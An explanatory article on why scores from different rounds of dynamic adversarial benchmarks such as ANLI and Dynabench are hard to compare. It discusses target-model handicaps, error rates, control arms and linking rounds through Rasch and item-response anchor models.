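# Comparing scores across rounds of dynamic benchmarks

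## What a round is and why its scores do not carry over

A machine learning benchmark is a set of test questions with recorded answers, on which researchers run their models and compare scores. Most benchmarks are static, so the questions never change. A dynamic benchmark has organisers who renew or extend the test set over time, usually in rounds, and usually by having people write questions that the best current model gets wrong. The approach spread around 2020 in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with text. Its best-known products are Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a test of reasoning about short passages that grew over three rounds, and Dynabench, a web platform that Facebook opened in September 2020 for researchers to run such rounds for many tasks.

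New questions keep the test hard, but they also mean that scores of 50% on one round and 50% on the next no longer refer to the same questions, or even to the same kind of question. How much this matters depends on how the organisers put a round together.

### Why static tests wear out

Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) reports that models took about 18 years to reach human level on MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, and about six to pass humans on the photo-labelling test ImageNet. They took one year on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) recall in *Dynabench* that GLUE's creators had thought it beyond the methods of the day. Researchers call such tests saturated because the best models score so close to the maximum that the tests no longer separate them.

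High scores also turned out to be weak evidence of skill. In natural language inference (NLI), the task is to say whether a text entails a statement, contradicts it or does neither. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained a model on the statements alone. It still correctly labelled 71.8% of SNLI, a standard NLI dataset, where guessing gives about a third. The model could not have been doing the task without the texts, so it had probably picked up habits of the people who wrote the statements, who may, for instance, use a negation when asked for a contradiction.

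Nie and colleagues proposed having people look for examples that the model gets wrong. If the model relies on a shortcut of this sort, a person who can see its answers will soon find examples where the shortcut fails, and those examples can serve as both a harder test and training data.

### One round of ANLI

A round starts with a target model, the model or group of models that annotators will try to fool. For round 1, Nie and colleagues used BERT-Large, a 2018 language model they had trained on SNLI and a second NLI dataset, MultiNLI. They hired annotators through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

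The annotator sees a passage, called the context, and a target label. In round 1, the passages were Wikipedia extracts of 250 to 600 characters. The annotator must write a statement for which the target label is correct but the model predicts a different one. After each attempt, the annotator immediately sees the probability the model gives each label and can use this to improve the next attempt. The task ends when the model gets one wrong or the annotator runs out of tries, with five allowed in round 1 and ten in later rounds. Annotators who succeed also write down why they think the model failed, and they earn a bonus if other people confirm the example.

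Two other people then check each apparent error, because a statement can "fool" the model simply by having the wrong label. If both agree with the writer, the example stands. If they disagree, a third person breaks the tie, and Nie and colleagues discard the example if the dispute remains. One passage from round 2 explains that melee weapons are used in hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The annotator had to produce a contradiction and wrote, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model answered that the passage entails this statement. Of the people who checked it, two chose contradiction and one chose neither contradiction nor entailment, so the example stayed.

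Nie and colleagues then put nearly all the material in the training set, including the attempts that the model got right, which nobody verified. The test set contains only verified errors of the target model, with 1,000 in each of the first two rounds and 1,200 in the third, divided equally among the three labels. Some come from annotators whose work is kept out of the training data, which limits how much a model can gain by learning annotators' styles.

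Finally, they train a new model on the old and new data together, and this becomes the next target. Round 2 used several copies of RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, that differed only in their random starting point. The system picked one copy at random for each turn, which kept annotators from exploiting the quirks of a single copy. Round 3 repeated this with the round 2 data added and included new kinds of text: news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to guides.

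### The first four Dynabench tasks

Dynabench took over ANLI's three rounds and added three more tasks. This is how they stood in 2021.

| Task | Rounds | Target models | Who wrote the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 (the fourth in progress) | BERT-Large, then groups of RoBERTa-Large models; two different architectures for round 4 | Crowdworkers |
| Question answering | 2 | BiDAF, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, each separately; then RoBERTa retrained on round 1 | Crowdworkers |
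| Sentiment analysis | 3 | RoBERTa, retrained after round 1 | Yelp reviewers in round 1; crowdworkers, mostly editing review sentences, in round 2 |
| Hate speech detection | 4 | RoBERTa, retrained after every round | 20 trained, hourly paid annotators |

The teams built their test sets differently, so the same score can mean different things. For question answering, *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) followed much the same rule as ANLI and kept only questions that the target model failed and that at least one of three other people could answer. For sentiment, *DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020) chose examples so that the target model would score exactly at chance. For hate speech, *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) put about a tenth of all entries in its test set, whether or not they had fooled the model. From round 2 on, half the entries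 were small rewrites that flip the label, which annotators composed without seeing the model's response. As a result, the first target model scores zero on its own round in ANLI, 33.3 in sentiment and 44.8 in hate speech (the last two on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms). A new model that scores 45 is therefore far better than the first target model in ANLI but barely better in hate speech.

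Meta (formerly Facebook) transferred Dynabench in 2022 to MLCommons, an industry benchmarking consortium, according to Contextual AI, and MLCommons formed a working group to develop it. The fourth NLI round seems never to have been released. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) still describes ANLI as an ongoing project, and no later release of that round is on record. In mid-2025, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* page still named Dynabench as the platform behind its benchmarks and described plans for three new tasks a year and a search for lasting funding. It is unclear whether the platform still runs in 2026.

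### The verified model error rate

A model scores zero on a test set made only of its own errors, however good the model is. Suppose annotators fool model A on one statement in five and model B on one in fifty. Each still scores zero on the test set from its own round, so the scores do not show that B was harder to fool.

The verified model error rate is the number of examples that the target model got wrong and whose labels other people confirmed as correct, divided by all the examples collected in the round. If annotators write 1,000 examples, the model mislabels 180 and checkers confirm the labels of 100 of those, the rate is 10%. The other 80 count as failures of the annotators.

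Nie and colleagues treat a lower rate as the sign of a better model, "assuming constant annotator quality and context-difficulty". ANLI itself did not keep to that assumption, since round 3 changed the texts. The limit on tries also rose from five to ten after round 1, and the extra tries all went to passages on which the annotator had already failed five times. That probably lowers the rate a little even if the model is no better.

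Published rates for the same task also differ between papers. For sentiment, Kiela and colleagues give a rate of 35.00% over 19,975 examples, while Potts and colleagues report about 19% for their second round, which has exactly the same number of examples. For hate speech, Kiela and colleagues give 43.90%, while Vidgen and colleagues give an error rate of 36.6% for a dataset of the same size. The gap is widest for NLI, with 33.24% on Dynabench and 9.52% over ANLI's three rounds. The Dynabench total exceeds ANLI's by only about a thousand examples, too few to explain the gap even if every one of them had fooled the model, so the counting rules must differ somewhere. Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing their rates across tasks because the interfaces and target models differ. It would be wise to apply the same caution to rates for one task from two different papers.

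### What a score on a round measures

In a round built like ANLI's, a new model's score is the probability that it gets an example right, given that the target model got it wrong and people confirmed the label. Using a different target model changes that condition, so the score measures something else. The annotators and source texts also affect what the score measures, because they determine which examples the target model was tested on.

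Bartolo and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the target model. They ran three collections in parallel, with the same instructions and the same kind of Wikipedia passage, and varied only the model that annotators had to beat. The weakest was BiDAF, which predates the BERT family. They then scored models trained on SQuAD, an ordinary question answering dataset, on all three test sets. RoBERTa reached an F1 of 64.3 on the questions written against BiDAF, 43.5 on those against BERT and 26.7 on those against RoBERTa. The model had the same training throughout, but someone who saw these as three successive rounds might conclude that it was getting worse.

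Part of that fall reflects harder questions, since people's scores also fell, from 78.5 on the BiDAF set to 73.7 on the RoBERTa set. But people lost only about 5 points, while the model lost nearly 38. Most of the extra difficulty seems specific to RoBERTa and models like it.

The choice of target model can even reverse a ranking. RoBERTa beats BERT by 43.5 to 35.9 on the questions written against BERT, but BERT beats RoBERTa by 28.9 to 26.7 on those written against RoBERTa. The target is at a disadvantage because its own failures define the round, so comparing it with another model is not quite fair even within that round.

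Some of the handicap is specific to one copy of a model. Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data with different random seeds and tested the new copies on questions that the original copy had all got wrong. The new copies got 18.9% of them exactly right on average, with no improvement to the model, so a new model's first 19 points on that test set are not evidence of progress. Using several copies as the target, as ANLI did from round 2, should reduce this problem, but it doesn't address weaknesses that all the copies share.

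The hate speech project shows how much the annotators can change. Vidgen and colleagues worked with a small team over four months, and report that its members grew more skilled and entered more adversarial content over time. The instructions changed too. In round 2, annotators received a list of known model weaknesses to aim at. Some had been entering the same template sentence repeatedly with different group names, and the organisers then banned this. In rounds 3 and 4, annotators took inspiration from real hateful content online. If a model scores lower on round 3 than on round 2, the reason may be the new target model, the more practised annotators or the new instructions, and readers cannot tell which from the two scores alone.

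Changing the source texts raises the same difficulty, as when ANLI moved beyond Wikipedia in round 3. Dynabench does not require organisers to keep any of this fixed. According to Thrush and colleagues, a task's owner may open a new round with entirely new texts and models, and may change the instructions at any time. There are good reasons to allow this, since a benchmark that never changed its texts would soon test a narrow skill. But an organiser who wants to compare rounds later has to decide beforehand what to keep fixed.

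### The reply from machine translation

Kiela and colleagues ask how anyone can compare results if the benchmark keeps changing, and concede that this is "probably the main hurdle" to adoption. They answer that researchers already work with changing tests. WMT, a yearly machine translation competition, issues new test sets each time, and the field accepts that a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with a human translation) on the 2016 set is not comparable with one on the 2014 set. In Kiela and colleagues' view, Dynabench differs only in planning for saturation instead of waiting for it.

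This is a good defence of changing the test. WMT stayed useful for years because all the entrants in a given year translated the same texts, so their scores could be compared. Scores within one round of a dynamic benchmark can be compared too, with some care about the target model.

The analogy with WMT concedes that scores cannot show whether models improved between two rounds. It also understates the problem for Dynabench. WMT's organisers took their 2014 and 2016 test sets from news articles without filtering for sentences that the previous year's winner had mistranslated, so any difference in difficulty between the two sets would be accidental. ANLI's rounds differ in difficulty by design, and the difference depends on the same models whose progress people want to measure.

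In the same paper, Kiela and colleagues say it would be a mistake to treat the latest round as the only test. They recommend scoring models on all rounds and on any good static test, perhaps with less weight on the older ones. They also hope researchers will upload their models to the platform, so that it can run old models on new test sets.

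## Reading scores round by round

ANLI's main results form a grid, with models down the side and rounds across the top. Nie and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet (a rival language model from 2019), each on one or more mixtures of training data. The models are obsolete, but the grid is still useful for learning which comparisons a dynamic benchmark allows. The most useful rows are below, with accuracy in per cent, where guessing scores about 33.

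| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (target in round 1) | SNLI, MultiNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| BERT | All | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet | All | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MultiNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| RoBERTa (target in round 2) | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, ANLI round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| RoBERTa (target in round 3) | The same plus ANLI round 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 |
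| RoBERTa | All | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

FEVER is a fact-checking dataset recast as NLI, and "all" means SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and the training sets of all three ANLI rounds.

### Comparing models within a round

The most reliable comparisons are between models within a column, because they are all tested on the same questions. When trained on all the data, RoBERTa scores 73.8 on round 1 and XLNet scores 67.6, which is ten points higher than BERT.

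Small gaps between scores may be due to chance. A score near 50% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000). If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the gap between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points. RoBERTa's lead of 6.2 points on round 1 is about three standard errors, while XLNet's lead of 1.8 points on round 2 is less than one and could easily be luck.

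The models being compared also need comparable training data. RoBERTa's score rises from 19.3 to 44.3 on round 2, and from 20.4 to 44.4 on round 3, once it has trained on that round's examples. The leaderboard in Nie and colleagues' code repository lists GPT-3, which had seen only a handful of examples, at 36.8 on round 1. The gap between that score and RoBERTa's 73.8 mostly reflects RoBERTa's training on the benchmark's examples.

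Some of what the models in this study learn doesn't depend on reading the passage. Nie and colleagues also trained a RoBERTa model on all the data but showed it only the statements. It scored 49.7, 46.3 and 42.8 on the three rounds. The full model scored 24 points higher on round 1, but only 2.6 points higher on round 2 and 1.6 on round 3. Nie and colleagues conclude that the later test sets are too hard for the models of the day to beat this statement-only baseline. A score of 48.9 on round 2 is therefore hardly evidence that a model used the passage at all, and anyone who publishes a new round should include the statement-only score.

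### Following one model across rounds

Comparing a model's scores across rounds is less reliable than comparing scores within a round. The fully trained RoBERTa scores 73.8, 48.9 and 44.4 on successive rounds. Nie and colleagues interpret such falls as a sign that the rounds get harder, which they say is true for all the architectures.

The fully trained models all score lower on each later round, but the size of the drop from round 1 to round 2 varies widely. BERT loses 9 points, XLNet 17 and RoBERTa 25. BERT loses the least because its round 1 score was already low, as annotators wrote that round to defeat a BERT model. RoBERTa loses the most because they wrote round 2 to defeat RoBERTa. Each drop therefore reflects both the difficulty of the questions and the way the annotators selected them.

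In some rows, the score rises from round 2 to round 3. The RoBERTa that served as round 2's target scored 19.3 on round 2 and 22.0 on round 3. GPT-3, which was never a target, scored 36.8, 34.0 and 40.2 on the three rounds, so it did best on the round that is supposed to be hardest.

The kinds of questions also changed. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) had an expert linguist label the reasoning needed for each of the 3,200 examples in ANLI's development sets, which come from the same process as the test sets. Numbers mattered in 40.8% of examples in round 1, 38.5% in round 2 and 20.3% in round 3. Basic inferences such as negation and comparison rose from 31.4% to 50.2%. This may be partly because later target models had trained on earlier rounds and become better with numbers, so annotators had to try something else. The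 new source texts also contributed, since numbers mattered in 39.7% of the Wikipedia examples but only 3.5% of the fiction examples. A model that handles dates badly and idioms well could score higher on round 3 than on round 1.

Score differences between text sources can reflect how the examples were selected, not just how difficult they are. Williams and colleagues report that a RoBERTa from round 3's target group gave the correct label an average probability of 0.55 on Wikipedia examples and between 0.22 and 0.26 on the other sources, and they call Wikipedia the least difficult. But all the examples from the other sources belong to round 3, where annotators had picked them for fooling this group of models. Most of the Wikipedia examples come from rounds 1 and 2, whose training data the model had already seen. There would probably be a gap even if fiction and news were no harder than Wikipedia.

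### Following the target models

The targets of the three rounds scored 0.0, 19.3 and 20.4, each on its own round's test. These scores do not show whether the best model improved from one round to the next.

Round 1's score is zero by design. Its target was a single copy of BERT, while the later targets were groups of copies, and a question that fooled one copy may not fool another. That change in procedure explains the rise from 0.0 to 19.3, and the further rise of 1.1 points is within sampling error. If round 1 had used several copies of BERT, its target would also have scored above zero.

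Because the later targets remain well below chance, Nie and colleagues infer that annotators found weaknesses common to RoBERTa models in general, not only to the copy they were trying to fool. This weakens comparisons within a round, because the handicap extends to every new model built on RoBERTa.

### How far the target's handicap reaches

RoBERTa leads XLNet on round 1 but trails it by 1.8 points on round 2 and 3.9 on round 3, the two rounds written against RoBERTa. Given the sampling error, this comparison alone is weak evidence. Later results in Nie and colleagues' repository provide stronger evidence. ALBERT, another relative of BERT that was never a target, ties with a retrained RoBERTa at 73.6 on round 1 but leads it by 58.6 to 49.3 on round 2 and 53.4 to 45.5 on round 3.

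The handicap also affects improved versions of the target. InfoBERT, a 2020 method applied to RoBERTa, beats ALBERT by 75.5 to 73.6 on round 1 but trails it by seven points on round 2. Someone who looked only at round 2 might dismiss the method, though the gap may be due to RoBERTa. Comparing InfoBERT with plain RoBERTa is fairer because both start from the same handicapped base.

Another possible explanation is that ALBERT is simply better at hard questions. Separating the two explanations requires varying the target and holding everything else fixed. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this with 18 models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, though they filtered existing questions instead of collecting new ones. They took four ordinary test sets and used one model at a time as the filter. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers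 on its internal representation of the questions, removed the questions that these classifiers usually got right, and repeated the process until few more dropped out. They then ranked all 18 models on the remaining questions.

Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest filter. But the order of the models changed with the choice of filter. Almost every model fell several places when the filter came from the same pretrained model, and none rose. Phang and colleagues point out that some reshuffling is expected when all the models score between 35% and 45%, because a few questions can then move a model several places. That would explain random changes in rank, but hardly why models fell so consistently when the filter shared their pretrained model.

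Their evidence on questions written by people is more limited, because only two of the models they evaluated, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, had been targets when those questions were collected. They trained models on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on ANLI's development sets. On rounds 2 and 3, most models performed at chance, RoBERTa-Large well below it, and the largest versions of DeBERTa, a newer and stronger model, above it. So a round written against one model can still identify a much better one, but it is less reliable for ranking models of similar strength when one of them is related to the target.

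Kiela and colleagues were less worried, noting that ANLI does not show "dramatically different results across models". They suggest targeting groups of different architectures if the problem grows. The suggestion is sensible, but ALBERT's nine-point lead on round 2, after a tie on round 1, is large enough to change a reader's conclusions. Phang and colleagues advise testing a wide range of models and not using the target itself to measure a dataset's difficulty. It would help if leaderboards marked every entry that shares a pretrained base with a round's target.

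### Error rates during collection

The verified model error rate avoids part of this problem because it counts the target's successes as well as its failures. Nie and colleagues report it for each round along with two measures of the annotators' effort.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified model error rate | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% | 6.92% |
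| Average tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Average seconds per verified error | 199 | 355 | 284 | 337 |
| Limit on tries per passage | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Target | One BERT | Several RoBERTas | Several RoBERTas, more training data | As for the whole round |

The target appeared to become more than twice as hard to fool between rounds 1 and 2. A good part of that change is probably real, because RoBERTa was a stronger model with more training data, but several other things also changed. Using several copies as the target would lower the error rate even if no single copy were better, and the higher limit on tries would raise the average number of tries. Pay went up as the rounds became harder, which may have raised the error rate if it led people to try harder. Nobody measured the size of any of these effects.

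The change from round 2 to the Wikipedia part of round 3 is easier to interpret because the limit on tries stayed at ten, both targets were groups of RoBERTa models, and both sets of passages came from Wikipedia. The rate fell from 8.07% to 6.92%. With about 47,000 examples in round 2 and 20,000 in the Wikipedia part of round 3, a simple calculation puts the standard error of that difference at about 0.2 points, so chance in the examples alone is unlikely to explain it. A different set of annotators could still account for some of it. The effort measures are also mixed. Nie and colleagues say that tries and time both increase in later rounds, but the average time fell after round 2, even on Wikipedia passages.

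Dynabench's rate of 33.24% for NLI is much higher than the rates in ANLI's later rounds, which fell below one in ten. Kiela and colleagues define the rate in nearly the same words as ANLI and mention ANLI's lower rates elsewhere in the paper, but they don't explain the difference, and no other published source seems to.

The 33.24% may describe only the fourth round, which had just begun. Dynabench lists 1,029 more NLI examples than ANLI has, and 342 errors out of 1,029 is 33.24%. This is weak support, since a randomly chosen percentage would match some whole number of errors about one time in ten. If the guess is right, the rate rose from under 9% in round 3 to 33% in round 4. But round 4 also had new passages, new targets and a new platform, so the rise would not show that models had become worse at NLI.

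### Adding a control

ANLI lacks a comparison group. If the organisers had kept the old target running beside the new one, any change in annotators, pay or instructions would have affected both. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) used such a design in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. They wanted to find out which way of collecting examples produces the best training data, but their experiment is also a good model for measuring progress.

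The study ran 20 rounds of NLI collection in three parallel arms. In each round, crowdworkers wrote 550 statements per arm about the same ten passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books. One arm had no model, one had a fixed RoBERTa, and one started with the same RoBERTa but retrained it after every round. All three arms ran at the same time of day, and no worker could take part in more than one. Other workers checked the labels.

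People fooled the fixed model at a roughly level rate over the 20 rounds, while the rate for the updated model fell. Wallace and colleagues attribute some variation in the fixed model's rate to differences between workers. If the task had become harder for people or the workers had become less careful, the fixed model's rate should have fallen too, so the improvement must have come mainly from updating the model.

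Wallace and colleagues also used a fixed test that did not depend on any target. Three of the paper's authors and five other researchers wrote 1,000 examples about the ten passages without a model in the loop. Crowdworkers labelled each example 15 times, and the team dropped 21 on which too few workers chose the intended answer. After 20 rounds, the best model from the updated arm scored 84.4%, a statistically significant lead over the final models from both other arms. People scored 93.2%. For the first four rounds, however, the arm with no model produced the best results, so a project that stopped then would have concluded that collecting examples without a model works best.

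The main weakness is that the improvement was narrow. By the end, the models had about 700 training examples per passage, a number Wallace and colleagues chose so that progress would be fast enough to study. On NLI tests with other texts, the final models from all three arms did about as well as the model they started from. The falling fooling rate therefore indicated real progress on the ten passages, but perhaps none on NLI in general. Showing broader progress would require new passages in each round, given to both the old and new targets.

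A control arm can be smaller than the main one. At an error rate of 8%, 2,000 examples would give a standard error of about 0.6 points. That is roughly 4% of the number ANLI collected in round 2, and would cost about $2,000 at the dollar or so per example that Kiela and colleagues quote for ANLI. The expense seems worthwhile to find out whether a fall in the error rate from 18% to 8% came from the model.

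Using a fixed outside test takes even less work. Vidgen and colleagues found that hate speech models from later rounds were harder to trick and also did better on HateCheck, a separate suite of diagnostic tests. According to Kiela and colleagues, the final model reached 94% on HateCheck. The annotators had become more skilled between rounds, which should have made the later models easier to fool, so the falling error rate may understate the improvement.

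### Weighting the rounds

Kiela and colleagues propose scoring models on every round, with an optional "recency-based discount factor" for older rounds. They want to keep the old rounds because a new model may forget what earlier models had learned. They do not say how large the discount should be, and ANLI's grid shows how much its size can affect scores.

With equal weights, the fully trained RoBERTa averages 55.7 and XLNet 55.5. If each round counts half as much as the one after it, the weights are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the averages become 49.9 for RoBERTa and 51.7 for XLNet. XLNet leads whenever each round counts more than about 5% less than the one after it, a discount probably too small for anyone to argue over.

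Neither ranking is reliable. The equal-weight averages each have a standard error of about 0.9 points, so a gap of 0.2 is too small to separate the models. XLNet's 1.9-point lead under discounting is only about 1.4 times its standard error, again assuming that the models' mistakes are unrelated. Retraining the models can also change the result. With the versions in Nie and colleagues' repository, XLNet leads even with equal weights, by 57.1 to 56.1.

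Discounting older rounds also increases the target model's disadvantage, because the newest round, which annotators wrote against the most recent target, gets the most weight. In ANLI this disadvantages RoBERTa, and on a benchmark that always uses the current leader as the target, it would regularly disadvantage the leader and related models. Equal weights reduce the effect but do not remove it, since RoBERTa was the target in two of the three rounds.

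The average also changes when a round is added. The same RoBERTa model averages 61.4 over rounds 1 and 2 and 55.7 over all three. A weighted average can therefore rank models only if they have all run on the same rounds. Organisers who publish one should fix the discount before they see the scores. They should also print the separate round scores beside it, since these show that RoBERTa's advantage over XLNet comes entirely from round 1.

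## Putting different rounds on one scale

Most old models have never been tested on a benchmark's newest round, and the best remedy is to test them on it. Where that is impossible, an organiser can estimate how scores on one round correspond to scores on another, which exam designers call linking. Linking needs fewer runs, but it relies on assumptions that adversarial rounds tend to violate.

### Running old models again

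Leaderboards traditionally collected scores or predictions from researchers, so they could not score old models on a new round. In *Dynaboard*, Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) asked researchers to upload the model itself to Dynabench, which took about ten lines of code for a simple BERT model. The platform could then run any uploaded model on any dataset, using the same virtual hardware, so it could score old models on new test sets (backward compatibility). The NLI leaderboard scored every model on SNLI, MultiNLI and all three ANLI rounds.

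Accuracy figures from such a system are directly comparable, but Dynascores from different dates are not. The Dynascore, which Dynaboard uses to rank models, combines accuracy with speed, memory use, fairness (whether answers stay the same when a name or pronoun changes) and robustness to typos and rewording. To add gigabytes to percentage points, Ma and colleagues calculate a conversion rate from the models on the board. They sort the models by accuracy, divide the memory gap between each pair of neighbours by the accuracy gap, and average the results. Adding a model changes the pairs and therefore the rate.

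Suppose a leaderboard gives equal weight to accuracy and saved memory. Model A scores 80 and saves 10 gigabytes, while model B scores 75 and saves 12. The exchange rate between memory and accuracy is 0.4 gigabytes per point, and both models get a Dynascore of 52.5. Adding model C, which scores 79 and saves 6 gigabytes, raises the rate to 2.75 and lowers A's Dynascore to 41.8 and B's to 39.7. A now leads by about two points, though neither A nor B has changed. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the score is "subject to change as more models are added". For tracking progress, it is safer to use the accuracy column or recompute all the Dynascores on the same day.

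Hosting works only if the organiser can access the model. Many leading models are now commercial products that outsiders use through a company's interface, and once the company withdraws one, they can no longer run it on a new round. Even if the model is still available, the software around it may have changed. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, describe how this affects agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. A provider's content filter may block a request before it reaches the model, and a test that scores only the answers will count this as the model's failure. One piece of software may also accept a badly formatted tool call that another rejects.

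Running new models on an old round avoids the need for old models, but the old questions may have leaked into the new models' training data. New questions are less likely to have leaked if the organiser runs all the models on them promptly, but old models may score so close to chance that their results are not very informative.

Corrections to a test also make its scores harder to compare. WorkBench, for example, is a fixed benchmark of 690 office tasks, such as booking meetings and sending email in a simulated workplace. In 2024, its creators reported that the best agent, GPT-4, completed 43% of them. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports 97.7% for Claude Fable 5, but a number of errors in the benchmark had been corrected between the two results. One task asked the agent to push back a meeting by two hours, which broke the task's own rule that no meeting should end after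 6pm, so an agent that rightly refused was marked wrong.

Styles and Miller ran GPT-4 on both versions, and it scored 49% on the old one and 57% on the corrected one, so the corrections account for eight points. The six points between the published 43% and the new 49% presumably come from changes in how they ran the test. Together, these 14 points are about a quarter of the apparent gain from 43% to 97.7%. Some of the rest may be due to leaks, because the tasks and answers have been public since 2024 and there is no private test set. Styles and Miller therefore treat the gain as an upper bound on real progress.

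The corrections changed the wording or recorded answer of only 56 tasks, or 8%, and changes to grading bring the share to about 14%. Readers could miss a revision that small if the benchmark kept the same name. The UK AI Security Institute's *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* describes a safeguard used in Inspect Evals, the institute's collection of AI tests. Each test has a version such as 3-A. The number goes up when an update could affect scores, and the letter changes when an update affects only how the test is called. In February 2026, MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, went from 3-A to 4-B, partly because the time limit per task had risen to six minutes. A better score on version 4 may be due only to the extra time.

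When a benchmark's version number changes, the institute recommends re-running the old models on the new version or running the new models on the old version. Each round of a dynamic benchmark also needs a version number, since organisers may correct a round after publishing it.

### Linking through anchor models

If some models have run on both rounds, they can serve as anchors for models that have run on only one. The simplest way to do this uses the Rasch model, a formula from 1960 for scoring exams. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) applies it to language models. If p is the probability of a correct answer, then

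ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty.

The left side is the log-odds of success. A model with an 80% chance of success has odds of 4 to 1, and a harder question divides those odds by some factor. Under the formula, this factor is the same for every model, which makes linking possible.

Strictly, the formula applies to single questions. Treating a whole round as one question of average difficulty is a shortcut that works best when the questions in a round are about equally hard. Suppose an anchor model scores 80% on the old round and 60% on the new one. Its odds fall from 4 to 1.5, a factor of 2.67. A new model that scores 75% on the new round has odds of 3 there. Multiplying by 2.67 gives odds of 8 on the old round, or a score of 88.9%.

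A second anchor can give a different answer.

| | Old round | New round | Odds divided by | Estimate for the new model on the old round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First anchor | 80% | 60% | 2.67 | 88.9% |
| Second anchor | 60% | 30% | 3.50 | 91.3% |

The 91.3% estimate implies about a fifth fewer errors than the 88.9% estimate. An organiser with only one anchor would not know about this disagreement. Averaging the two shifts in log-odds gives 90.2%, and the spread between anchors gives a first idea of how far to trust that average.

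The second anchor would be a poor choice for NLI, because its 30% on the new round is below chance. The Rasch formula assumes that scores can fall to zero, so a score at or below chance does not show how hard the round is. Good anchors score well above chance and well below the maximum on both rounds.

Zhu and colleagues recommend running anchors on both versions whenever a benchmark changes. If all the scores shift by about the same amount and the ranking holds, they would publish the versions as a linked series, with the evidence for the link. Otherwise, they would treat them as separate tests. This is sensible, but the shifts should be measured in log-odds. A shift that takes one anchor from 80% to 60% would take another from 95% to only 87.7%. Someone comparing percentages would see drops of 20 and about 7 points and wrongly reject the link.

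Exams for people usually use repeated questions as anchors, because few people sit every version. The same models can answer every set of questions, so *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) can link the sets through the models themselves. For each benchmark, it uses between 3,467 and 4,680 models that all answered every question.

Organisers of a dynamic benchmark could also repeat some questions across rounds, though these may become easier as they leak or as models train on similar material. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) recommends estimating one transformation from all the repeated questions, which requires the set as a whole to stay stable, but not each question. This helps if a few questions drift in different directions, but not if all the repeated questions leak.

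### Scales that grow with the benchmark

Linking each round to the one before lets small errors build up. Some recent systems instead fix a scale at the start and place new material on it. They use item response theory, a family of statistical models that includes the Rasch model.

In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) fit a statistical model to a pool of reference models' answers on a first dataset. It is more flexible than the Rasch model because it gives each reference model several abilities and lets each question depend on them to different degrees. They group similar questions, choose one from each group as an anchor, and permanently fix the anchors' estimated properties. When they add a new dataset, they estimate the properties of its questions without changing the old anchors. A new model then answers only the anchor questions, and they predict its score on the rest.

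They tried this on 395 models and six datasets from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and on 428 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were off by two to three percentage points on average, and the error did not build up as they added datasets. The predicted and true rankings had a correlation of 0.94 on the leaderboard datasets, but averaging scores on 100 randomly chosen questions gave 0.91. The statistical model helps more when there are fewer anchors.

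The number of models required is a bigger obstacle. On the leaderboard datasets, results were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable at around 100, though 25 were enough on MMLU. ANLI's original grid has only three architectures. Habba and colleagues' results also may not carry over to adversarial rounds, because they added existing datasets in random order, and none was written to defeat the latest model in the pool.

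Dynamic Boundary Evaluation comes closer to an adversarial benchmark. Wang, Yu and Zhang (*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, 2026) built separate scales for refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following instructions with constraints, and resisting pressure to agree with the user. Nine models answered each question 40 times, and a Rasch fit gave each question a fixed difficulty. If a new model falls outside the range of the nine, a search program combines basic requests with complications, such as a role-play frame or a length limit, until it finds questions that the new model passes about half the time. The nine reference models then answer these questions too, which places the new questions on the old scale.

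This has two advantages over ANLI's procedure. The search selects questions of middling difficulty for the new model, whereas ANLI's annotators looked for failures, and the difficulty estimates come from other models. Leaving out any one of the nine models moved that model's estimated ability by at most 0.082 on the log-odds scale. The difficulty estimates for individual questions moved more, by about 2.5 to 3.6 times what chance alone would produce under the Rasch model.

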